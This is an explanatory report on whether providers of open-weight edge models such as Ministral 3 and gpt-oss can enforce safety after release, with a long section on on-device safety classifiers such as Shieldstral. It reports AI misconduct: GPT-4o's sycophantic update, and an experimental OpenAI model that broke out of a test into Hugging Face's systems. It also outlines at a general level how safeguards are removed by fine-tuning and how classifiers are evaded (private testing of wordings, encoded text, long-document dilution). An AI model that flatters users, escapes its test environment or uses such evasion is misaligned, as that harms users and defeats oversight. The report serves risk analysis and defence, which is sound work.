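# Open-weight edge models and whether their providers can enforce safety after release

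## Open weights, edge devices and what enforcement requires

An open-weight edge model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is small enough to run on a phone, laptop or other local device, and whose weights anyone may download, copy and change. Weights are numbers that set how strongly each node in a neural network influences the others. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good enough to use. The model consists of these weights and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them in the right order, so anyone who has the weights file can run it.

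Most people use AI through hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A hosted model stays on the servers of its provider, the organisation that trained it, and users send requests over the internet. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights as a file. This doesn't necessarily make the model open source, because the training data and code may stay private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts only some open-weight models as open source. For safety, the weights matter most, since they are all a person needs to run the model and to train it further.

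Providers protect against misuse of hosted models by training them to decline harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse and closing accounts. Much of this depends on a server that the provider runs. An open-weight edge model runs on somebody else's machine without such a server, so the question is how much protection remains.

### Weights, memory and fine-tuning

The French company Mistral AI released a typical family of these models, Ministral 3, on 2 December 2025. It comes in three sizes, with 3 billion (3B), 8 billion (8B) and 14 billion (14B) parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and nearly all of them are weights. For each size, Mistral published a base model, an instruct model for chat, and a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. All nine models accept images as well as text and carry the Apache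 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, including commercially. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) lists hardware for them that includes desktop PCs, laptops and Nvidia's Jetson devices, which are small computers for robots and other machines.

Whether a model fits on a device is mostly a matter of memory, and the arithmetic is short:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

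A model with 3 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, a common format for finished models, needs about 6 GB of memory, which is more than most phones can spare for one app. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 1.5 GB. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so the software rounds each parameter to a much coarser scale. It usually limits the loss of accuracy by using a shared scaling factor for each small group of parameters.

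| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |

Actual memory requirements are higher. The smallest Ministral 3 combines a 3.4B language model with a 0.4B component that processes images, so it takes up 7.6 GB at 16 bits and 1.9 GB at 4. The program also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the models can take in up to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists 16 GB of graphics memory as enough for the 16-bit version and less than 8 GB for a quantized one. Red Hat's *Ministral 3 14B Instruct 2512* lists 24 GB for the largest model at 8 bits. On the day of release, Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing Mistral 3* that the 3B model was a file of about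 3 GB and that a Hugging Face developer already had it running in a web browser.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and Mistral used it to make its own chat models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes the process. Mistral started with an older 24B model and pruned it by cutting out the parts that contribute least. It then trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one's predictions, a technique called distillation, and repeated both steps to produce base models down to 3B. To make the instruct models, it fine-tuned each base model on instructions paired with good responses. Finally, it had the model write two answers to the same prompt, ranked them with a separate reward model, and trained the model towards the preferred answer.

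Providers that use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing what it knows, do so at this late stage. A person with the weights can use the same kind of training to teach different behavior, or start from the base model, which has not been through the instruct stage. There are ordinary reasons to do so. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) reports training the 3B base model to describe what a protein does from its sequence. The researchers chose the base version so that their training would not compete with earlier instruction tuning, and the 4-bit model loaded in under 3 GB of graphics memory. Hugging Face lists 55 fine-tuned descendants and 42 quantized versions of that base model, counting only those whose makers chose to publish them there.

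Small models are also more capable than their size suggests. Mistral AI reports that the 3B reasoning model scores 53% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 72% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students. Shrinking the model reduced its factual knowledge more than its skill. The 3B base model answers 59% of the questions on a trivia test, compared with 79% for its 24B parent, but it does slightly better than the parent on a mathematics test. The 3B model is still well short of the frontier, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for treating advanced open-weight models separately because the risks it considers come mainly with very broad and still-emerging capabilities. For a 3B model, the likelier harms are probably fraud, harassment and unsuitable answers to children. These harms are smaller, but a provider that wants to prevent them faces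 the same loss of control.

### Four powers and who holds them

Enforcement is the power to detect and block misuse, and to correct and withdraw the model, even when the person using it objects. Being able to act despite that objection separates enforcement from advice. A provider that publishes safety instructions or a better version of its model may do a great deal of good, but only among people who want to follow the instructions or adopt the new version.

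Seeing means knowing what people ask the model and what it answers. Blocking means stopping a particular request or shutting out a particular user. Correcting means changing the model's behaviour for everyone who uses it, and withdrawing means ending its use. Who can do these things depends on how the model reaches its users. In a third arrangement, between hosting and open download, the owner of a platform such as a phone's operating system builds a model into it and lets apps use the model without giving them the weights.

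| Power | Hosted model | Model locked inside a platform | Open download |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Provider, since every request crosses its servers | Platform owner, if the device reports back | Only the person running the copy |
| Block | Provider, by filter or by closing an account | Platform owner, through built-in filters and rules for apps | Only the person running the copy |
| Correct | Provider, for all users at once | Platform owner, when the device takes an update | Provider can offer a new version; each user decides whether to install it |
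| Withdraw | Provider, by switching the model off | Platform owner, through an update | Nobody, for copies that people already have |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access to models as a spectrum, from systems a company keeps for internal use to full release of weights, data and code. It places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, monitor usage, revoke access or shut the system down.

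Whoever runs a copy of a model is the one able to monitor its use or shut it off. Mistral gives away the weights of Ministral 3 and also sells access to the model on its own servers, where it can log a request, refuse it, or change the model that answers it. If a customer runs the weights on a laptop instead, Mistral does not know that the requests exist. Amazon and Microsoft also offer the models through their cloud services, where they are the ones in a position to monitor use and shut off access.

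A provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly. At 5:21 in the afternoon on 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, received a US government order to end foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and it announced this the same day. It disputed the grounds for the order. It understood the government's concern to be a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, which it said had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. The episode also explains part of the appeal of open weights, because people who use a hosted model properly can still lose it if a government intervenes or the provider changes its plans, whereas neither can take away a model stored on their own machines.

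*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why the risks of open-weight models are hard to manage, focusing largely on the control that providers lack after release. Users can switch off any safety tool outside the model, and they can alter the model itself to strip its safeguards or add harmful abilities. Copies spread quickly, and no one can recall them. Developers of hosted models can check who their customers are, look for misuse and enforce their usage rules, but nobody can do this for a model that runs in thousands of separate places.

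Because use is so scattered, researchers also struggle to find out where a model has gone and what people do with it. Without that information, it is hard to weigh benefits against harms or decide where to intervene. Responsibility is also hard to trace, because several people often modify the same open-weight model. One person may fine-tune it, another merge it with a second model, a third compress it, and a company in another country build it into a product. Any of them may introduce a fault, and it can be difficult to establish afterwards who did. According to Casper and colleagues, the absence of central control is also the source of open-weight models' benefits, including independent safety research and a wider distribution of power.

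### Three holders

A holder is anyone with a copy of the weights, and a deployer is a holder who builds the model into an app, product or device. A safeguard's usefulness depends heavily on the holder's aims. Three imaginary holders of Ministral 3 3B represent most of those aims.

The first is a developer who makes a homework app for schools. She wants the model to refuse requests for sexual or violent material, and she would add her own protections if she knew which ones worked, so nobody has to enforce anything against her. But a downloaded model comes without the surrounding system that a hosted service includes. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, OpenAI warns that developers may have to add safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. If she does this, she gains some of the four powers over her own users, since she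 can filter what pupils type and update the app, but Mistral gains none of them.

The second is a hobbyist who wants a chattier assistant. He fine-tunes the model on a few thousand lines of friendly conversation, quantizes it to 4 bits so that it fits on an old laptop, and puts the result online. He may remove safeguards without meaning to. Casper and colleagues review experiments showing that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released, and that quantization can also impair safety. Unless he tests for this, he will not notice, and neither will the people who download his version, who might include the school developer.

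The third holder wants the safeguards gone, perhaps to write fraudulent emails in bulk, and experience suggests he will succeed. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one. He may not need the skill to do it himself, because Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

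This holder is "hostile" to the safeguards, but not necessarily to other people. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reports that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with American commercial models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A provider that could fully enforce its safeguards on every copy could have stopped that investigation as well as the fraud.

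### The argument that enforcement ends at release

If enforcement means overriding a holder of the weights who objects, there is a simple argument, based on three premises, that no provider of an open-weight model can enforce safety after release.

1. The holder controls the computation. The model runs on the holder's machine, in software that the holder chose and can edit.
2. Every safeguard is part of that computation, either as a separate program or as a pattern in the weights.
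3. The provider has no channel back. The copy does not report to the provider, and it does not need the provider's permission to run.

When someone types a request into Ministral 3 on a laptop, a program loads the weights, converts the text into tokens, calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one and repeats. The holder of the weights can remove or change every safeguard in this process. They can delete the system prompt, which is the standing instructions at the head of a conversation. They can choose not to run a safety classifier, a separate model that judges whether a prompt or response breaks a policy, such as the 3B-parameter *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026). Refusals come from the weights themselves, which the holder can change by fine-tuning. Because the software doesn't report back to the provider, the provider does not learn of any of these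 changes. The provider therefore cannot see or block misuse, and cannot correct or withdraw the model against the holder's will.

The argument is valid, and its premises look close to true for a plain download like Ministral 3. But each step has met a serious objection, and the objections differ in how much ability to enforce safety they would leave the provider.

Locked hardware would take control of the computation away from whoever holds the model. In the version that Casper and colleagues discuss, a developer ties the model to specific secure hardware, and a chain of cryptographic checks confirms that it runs only there. Established software already uses such methods. Casper and colleagues point out that a model locked this way is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run it independently. They also expect the need for specialised hardware to confine the method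 to niche uses. Hardware locks can restore enforcement for models that never leave the secure hardware, but not for Ministral 3, whose weights already circulate as ordinary files.

A capability that the model never learned is a better counterexample to the second premise. Someone who holds the weights can remove a filter or a refusal, but would have to add the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Choosing the training data carefully is therefore a promising safeguard. Results so far are mixed, and a model trained without material on a dangerous subject may still answer questions about it when someone supplies a textbook. Even where the method works, the provider has to apply it before release and still cannot monitor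 or change the released copies afterwards.

Someone who holds a model's weights can strip out a safeguard, but it doesn't follow that they will. Many people give up when something takes effort, and a safeguard that took months of expert work to undo would stop nearly everyone. Researchers call the effort needed to undo a safeguard built into the weights its tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any such safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the work burdensome. They doubt that anyone has made it burdensome enough, because even when a model withstands thousands of training steps, an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. One capable person can also remove the safeguard and upload the result, so other wrongdoers don't have to do the work themselves. Greater tamper resistance should help most with hobbyists, who aren't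 trying to remove anything and stop fine-tuning long before a determined attacker would.

Finally, the law can reach the person or company that holds a model, even though it cannot alter the file. The school developer has a registered business and customers who could sue, and hosting sites and cloud companies have addresses too. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. I see two limits to legal enforcement. Somebody has to notice the misuse before a court can act on it, and an anonymous holder abroad may be out of reach.

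It is also easier to share model weights across borders than to enforce court orders across them, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

### A rollback and a release

OpenAI has been on both sides of the boundary within four months. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific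 test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

OpenAI could correct and withdraw the update because it controlled the servers. Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they knew that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was complete within five days of the first rollout, and users did not have to agree to it or even know about it. Blocking individual users would not have helped, because the fault was in the model.

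On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. At 4 bits per weight, the larger model should need about 60 GB of memory and the smaller about 10 GB, so only the smaller might run on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI acknowledged at release that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues report that the larger model alone has since drawn more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. They use the same two cases to show what it means for a release to be irreversible.

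The GPT-4o rollback dealt with a real fault, whereas OpenAI stated the limits on gpt-oss in advance. To compare the two directly, suppose the April fault had been in the gpt-oss weights when they were released. OpenAI could not have monitored early use, and would have had to wait for complaints from people who recognised the problem and traced it to the model. It could not have changed the system prompt, because each deployer writes their own. It could have replaced the file on its own download page with a repaired one, but the fault would have persisted wherever holders kept using the old copy.

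The school developer would probably have installed the repair once she had heard of it and checked that her app still worked. The hobbyist would have had a reason to delay, because he would have had to repeat his fine-tuning on the new weights. A holder building a companion app to keep lonely people talking might have preferred the faulty version.

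## A separate safety classifier shipped beside the model

The developer of the homework app can protect her pupils by running a separate safety classifier that checks each prompt before it reaches the chat model and each response before it reaches the pupil. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls classifiers a primary layer of defence for the company's own models, and reports that in some launches safety checks by a reasoning model used up to 16% of all computing power.

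Several providers now publish open-weight classifiers, so a deployer can run one without a server. Because a classifier has its own weights, it keeps working when somebody changes the chat model. If the school developer unknowingly installed the hobbyist's altered copy of Ministral 3, a classifier beside it would still check that copy's output.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3B classifier built on the smallest Ministral 3 base model, on 4 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It answers one yes-or-no question about one piece of content, which may be text, an image or both. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, a fixed system message restricts the answer to "yes" or "no", and the deployer fills in three fields.

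| Field | Purpose | Example for the homework app |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Sets the context and the strictness | Moderate strictly for an app used by children aged 11 to 14 |
| Query | Asks one yes-or-no question | Does this message ask for sexual material? |
| Document | Holds the content to check | The pupil's message, alone or with the chat model's response |

Shieldstral processes this text once and assigns a number to each token that could come next. The software keeps only the numbers for "yes" and "no", called z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

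s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose a pupil's message gives z_yes = 1.2 and z_no = −0.3. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(−0.3) is about 0.74, so s = 3.32 ÷ 4.06, or about 0.82. The default threshold is 0.5, so the app flags the message. The score depends only on the difference between z_yes and z_no, so a difference of 1.5 always gives about 0.82, and a threshold of 0.5 flags content whenever z_yes is greater than z_no.

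A deployer who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold. At 0.9 this message would pass, because a score of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.2. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the score as calibrated, which would mean that about 82% of items scoring 0.82 break the policy. Calvi and colleagues, who developed the model, report how often its verdicts were right but no test of calibration. Until the school developer has tested the classifier on her own pupils' prompts, she should use the score to rank messages, not as a probability.

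The wording of the query also matters, because a question such as "Is this image safe from violence?" reverses the meaning of a high score. About 30% of the phrasings in Shieldstral's image training took that form. A deployer who words a query this way and forgets to reverse the blocking rule will block harmless images and show violent ones.

### Training on near misses

Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million samples so that it could follow policies that were not in its training data. Public text datasets supplied 45.2 million samples, a language model generated 4.4 million, and the remaining 4.5 million include images. The public datasets had incompatible labels, since some marked a text only as safe or unsafe while others used long lists of categories. The developers converted all of them to the format of instruction, query and document, varied the wording, and used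 another language model to remove samples whose labels looked wrong.

Much of the training consists of contrastive pairs, in which the same text appears with two different questions. One training text encourages somebody to wait until people are asleep and then set the place on fire. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a related category that the text doesn't fall under. A model that has only learned to recognise harmful text would answer "yes" to both and get one wrong. A language model produced more of these pairs by rewriting harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a similar one.

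The effect shows up in two measurements. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them, and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Calvi and colleagues used a set of near misses to test the classifier at each stage of training. The Ministral base model never flagged a violation, so its recall was zero. After training on the public data, precision was 90.8% but recall was only 46.0%, for an F1 of 61.1%. With the generated pairs, the classifier caught about twice as many violations, raising recall to 95.0%, but more false alarms cut precision to 75.9%. F1 rose to 84.4%.

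The last step merged three models using a kind of weighted average of their weights. The version trained on all the data counted for 0.6, the version trained only on public data for 0.3, and the ordinary Ministral 3 chat model for 0.1. On the same test, the merged model reached 92.0% precision and 85.7% recall, for an F1 of 88.7%. It also recovered most of the small loss that the generated data had caused on a standard benchmark.

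### Results against larger classifiers

Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral with ten other classifiers on 16 benchmarks. Its average F1 on text was 84.9%, level with gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI with 21 billion parameters. On images it averaged 83.8%, ahead of the runner-up, OmniGuard-7B, at 77.6%. On a test of fine-grained policies, Shieldstral scored 91.3%, below the OpenAI model's 94.1%. Calvi and colleagues think the OpenAI model handles unfamiliar policies better because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, but doing so is much slower than producing a single token.

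The averages conceal some wide gaps, as a selection from Mistral's figures shows.

| Benchmark | Shieldstral F1 | Best rival that Mistral lists |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1% | 79.8% (gpt-oss-safeguard-20B) |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4% | 84.0% (gpt-oss-safeguard-20B) |
| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 70.3% | 86.1% (Nemotron-3.5, 4B) |
| VLGuard, images | 97.7% | 88.5% (OmniGuard-7B) |
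| LlavaGuard, images | 72.0% | 81.4% (LlavaGuard-7B) |

For a homework app, the scores on individual policies may be more useful than any average. In the fine-grained test, Shieldstral scored 96.6% on pornography, 90.3% on bullying and 88.5% on child grooming. It did worst on the broad category of mass violence, at 72.6%.

Mistral chose the public benchmarks and wrote the policy test itself. Language models generated the texts for the policy test and checked the labels, so a high score partly measures agreement between models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found that one of the public benchmarks labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, and *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard often disagree with human labels. A lead of one or two points therefore means little. These problems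 are less likely to explain the 16-point deficit on RTP-LX against a rival of about the same size.

litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a version that a group on Hugging Face converted for phones, includes a small outside check on 200 items from the OpenAI Moderation set. The original Shieldstral scored 85.0% on those items, slightly above Mistral's figure for the full set.

### Earlier classifiers for phones

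Meta had shown two years earlier that a classifier could run on an Android phone. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) started from a small 2.8 GB Llama language model. They removed four of its 16 layers, narrowed the others and stored the weights at 4 bits. They also cut its output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 20, since the classifier only needs "safe", "unsafe", the numbers of 14 harm categories and a few formatting marks. They then trained it to imitate a larger Llama Guard. The resulting model took up 440 MB. On a Motorola phone, it produced the first token within 2.5 seconds and generated at least 30 tokens a second.

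That test measured speed. To measure accuracy, Fedorov and colleagues used an internal Meta dataset. In English, the small model had an F1 score of 90.4% and wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless items. It slightly outperformed the uncompressed version, so compression does not seem to have reduced its accuracy in English.

In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) built a far smaller classifier, with 15 million parameters. It checks only prompts, and either passes them to the chat model or returns a refusal. They trained it on 2,440 prompts written by GPT-4o, half of which a chat model should answer and half it should not. On three phones it took an average of about 135 milliseconds per prompt, a delay few users would notice. It also greatly reduced unsafe responses from weakly protected chat models. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, gave unsafe responses to 86% of one set of plainly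 harmful requests without the filter and to 12% with it.

Nakka and colleagues report an overall filtering accuracy of 94% for LiteLMGuard. But every prompt in that test was harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier also correctly classified 97.75% of the prompts in a mixed set, though GPT-4o had written those prompts too. Neither test measured how many real homework questions the classifier would refuse.

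### False alarms when harm is rare

Half of the items in litert-community's test were unsafe. The share would be much smaller in a homework app, which changes what a classifier's accuracy means in practice. Suppose that pupils send a million prompts, 0.5% of which are harmful, and that the classifier catches 88% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

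| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 4,400 | 600 | 5,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 29,850 | 965,150 | 995,000 |

The classifier catches most harmful prompts, but only about one in eight of its flags is correct. Its F1 on this traffic is 22%, whereas the same error rates would give an F1 of 92% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A class of 30 pupils who each send 20 prompts a day would trigger about 18 false alarms daily, some probably from questions about reproduction in biology or massacres in history.

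Measured error rates can be worse than these. At the 8.4% rate Fedorov and colleagues found for English, there would be about 84,000 false alarms. The phone version of Shieldstral did worse still on litert-community's test, where it caught 96% of the unsafe items with a precision of 78%, which works out to about 27 false alarms for every 100 harmless items. The test used only a broad question about whether the content was unsafe, and harmless items in a moderation dataset are probably harder to tell from unsafe ones than ordinary homework is, so the developer should expect a lower rate, though she would have to measure it to know.

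False alarms can outnumber misses even when unsafe responses are fairly common. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports on a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters, tested on 29,053 responses, of which 16.6% were unsafe. It missed 360 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless ones. Its developers had used failures on this benchmark to seed new training data, so these results may overstate its accuracy.

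Deployers can reduce false alarms in several ways. Raising the classifier's threshold produces fewer of them but lets more harmful content through. Checking responses instead of prompts avoids flagging a pupil whose alarming question gets a sensible answer. OpenAI uses two stages for subjects such as self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model reviews only that. A phone could do the same by running a filter the size of LiteLMGuard before Shieldstral, but anything the filter missed would never reach Shieldstral. An app that works offline also has nobody to review doubtful cases, so it has to respond to each flag automatically.

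### The cost of a second model

Shieldstral is about as large as the chat model it would protect. At 4 bits, litert-community's text version is a 2.20 GiB file, and the smallest Ministral 3 needs another 1.9 GB. On an iPhone 17 Pro, the classifier used 1.2 to 1.5 GB of working memory and took about 1.8 seconds to classify a 95-token prompt and 10 to 12 seconds to classify an image.

Those times add up, because Shieldstral answers one question per run. Checking both the prompt and the response against five separate policies would take ten runs and at least 18 seconds. Mistral suggests listing the categories in the instruction and asking a single broad question instead. This is much faster but somewhat less precise than asking specific questions, and the result does not identify which rule a message broke.

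If a classifier needs the complete response, the app must either delay the answer or risk showing the pupil harmful text before the check is done. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Chinese Qwen models, describes a classifier that checks each token as the chat model produces it. It comes in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, and the team reports that it is only slightly less accurate than the version that waits for the full text.

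Most phones have room only for a quantized classifier. According to litert-community, even the 8-bit version of Shieldstral is too big for an iPhone app. Quantization can weaken a chat model's refusals, and *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found that tests of general quality do not reliably reveal the damage. The direct evidence for Shieldstral is reassuring, since the 4-bit copy gave a different verdict from the original on four or five of the 200 test items, all of them close calls, and its F1 barely changed.

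Two hundred items, however, are too few to show whether compression has made the classifier worse in a rare category or a minor language. In Meta's more thorough comparison, the compressed Llama Guard kept its accuracy in English but fell from 93.9% to 87.3% in French and from 87.5% to 83.3% in Indonesian. Hardware also affects the scores. When litert-community ran the same 8-bit Shieldstral weights on a CPU and a GPU, the scores differed by more than they did between the 4-bit and 8-bit versions on the same hardware. This hardly affects verdicts at the default threshold, but a deployer who wants a different threshold should choose it by testing on the kind of device that pupils will use.

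### Weaker languages and long documents

Calvi and colleagues report that Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.4% on English prompts, 77.9% on Arabic and 55.5% on Indonesian. Mistral lists Arabic among the model's 12 languages, but not Indonesian. The Indonesian prompts seem to be hard for every classifier, since the best score was 78.5%, but Shieldstral trails that by 23 points. It scored 94.1% on Indonesian responses. A developer in Jakarta would therefore do better to use it to check the chat model's responses than the pupil's prompts.

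Other classifiers have similar gaps. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. A likely cause is the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that multilingual classifiers depend heavily on machine-translated English safety data, which will contain few of the insults and euphemisms that people use in Hindi. A long list of supported languages on a classifier's model page is therefore weak evidence that it protects speakers of each language equally.

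Long inputs cause larger losses in recall. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and ran the result through 15 classifier set-ups. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the unsafe passages in 256-word texts but only 25% in 32,768-word texts. When Chen and colleagues instead filled long texts with copies of the unsafe passage, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore occurs because the unsafe passage becomes a tiny share of the text.

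Gpt-oss-safeguard-20B dropped from 84% to 69%, and Llama Guard 3-8B from 66% to 15%. These results don't include Shieldstral, but Mistral warns that it is less reliable on very long documents and says it is working on the problem. The chat model accepts up to 256,000 tokens, whereas Mistral trained Shieldstral on inputs of at most 32,000 and the phone version accepts 4,096. A pupil who pastes in a long article could exceed that limit.

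In tests by Chen and colleagues, cutting a text into pieces and checking each one improved the average performance of six classifiers by 22% when the settings were chosen to suit the text's length. This is practical on a server but slow on a phone. At the 56 tokens a second that litert-community measured, checking 4,000 tokens would take over a minute, however the app divides them.

Some users will also try to get past the classifier. Mistral acknowledges that encoded or oddly transliterated text can make the classifier less reliable. Open weights make evasion easier because someone can test wordings on a private copy until one passes, without the school developer seeing the failed attempts.

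### Fixed and adjustable policies

Meta trained Llama Guard on its own list of harm categories, 14 of them in the phone version. The list is in the prompt, where a deployer can change it without retraining, but the model was trained on examples labelled with Meta's categories. Qwen3Guard also has its own categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics". It adds a middle label, "controversial", which a deployer can treat as unsafe in a strict mode or as safe in a loose one. Neither mode is best for every dataset. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode on one set of English prompts, but 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode on ToxicChat, evidently because the people who labelled the two datasets had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

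A classifier trained on one list of categories can do badly when it has to apply rules from another source. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested classifiers on 27 rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. The first Llama Guard and its successor, both trained on Meta's own categories, had average F1 scores of 13% and 48%.

Mistral and OpenAI designed Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard to follow policies that deployers write themselves. The school developer could forbid the app from writing whole essays for pupils, which no general list of harms would include, and change the rule next term without retraining the classifier. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. A provider concerned about one serious harm may therefore do better to train a classifier for it than to rely on a written policy.

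An adjustable policy also lets the deployer set the rules. Anyone who runs Llama Guard with its standard prompt applies Meta's definitions of harm, whereas Mistral's Shieldstral applies a rule the deployer writes. An employer could use it to score messages for criticism of the company as easily as for violence.

### Who decides whether the classifier runs

Mistral's chat model, Ministral 3, and its safety classifier, Shieldstral, are separate downloads, and the chat model works without the classifier. According to *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, Mistral does not offer the classifier on its own servers, so anyone who wants it has to host it. OpenAI does not serve its classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, through ChatGPT or its API either, and lets developers decide "how, if at all" to use the verdicts. OpenAI applies the same technique to its hosted models, but there the check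 is compulsory, and OpenAI decides how to use the verdicts and can tighten a policy for every user at once.

Mistral cannot correct the copies of Shieldstral that deployers already use, just as it cannot correct their copies of the chat model. If the company learned that the classifier was missing a certain kind of grooming message, it could publish a better version, but the old one would stay in the homework app until the developer replaced it.

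The fraudster never installs the classifier. Nakka and colleagues gave their test app a setting that turned LiteLMGuard off, to compare responses with and without it, and anyone who writes the software around a local model can do the same. Packing the chat model and the classifier into one download would not prevent this, since the holder could still run the chat model alone. Even an installed classifier may not block anything. The score s never exceeds 1, so a company that sets the threshold to 1 can truthfully say that it runs Shieldstral while blocking nothing. A phone maker can require a classifier in apps that use its built-in model, but only because it controls the platform.

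Most deployers, however, are not hostile. A company with customers and a reputation wants its product to be safe but lacks the means to build a classifier from scratch. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with the chat platform Discord and developed it with ROOST, a group that promotes open safety tools, which suggests that demand exists. It is unclear how far that demand extends to small developers. Shieldstral's Hugging Face page has shown as few as 166 downloads in a month, though that count may date from soon after its release.

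If most deployers are willing but busy, defaults matter a great deal. A provider could switch the classifier on in the sample code that developers copy, supply tested policies for common uses such as children's apps, and publish false-alarm rates for realistic traffic. litert-community found that the wording of the query and the threshold both change the balance of errors substantially, so a developer who starts from a poor example may see so many false alarms that she turns the classifier off.

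Good defaults would help most with harms that arise through carelessness, such as an unsuitable answer to a child, but would not help against bulk fraud. They are part of the software around the model, so they are easily lost when someone shares the weights. When the hobbyist uploads his chattier version of Ministral 3, he includes only the chat model, so the people who download it start without a classifier.

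## Refusal training and attempts to make it last

When someone uploads a copy of an open-weight model, the only safeguards included are those in the weights. In most chat models, these come from refusal training. The provider collects harmful requests, pairs each with a reply that declines it, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The provider may then train the model to prefer a refusal over a compliant answer to the same request.

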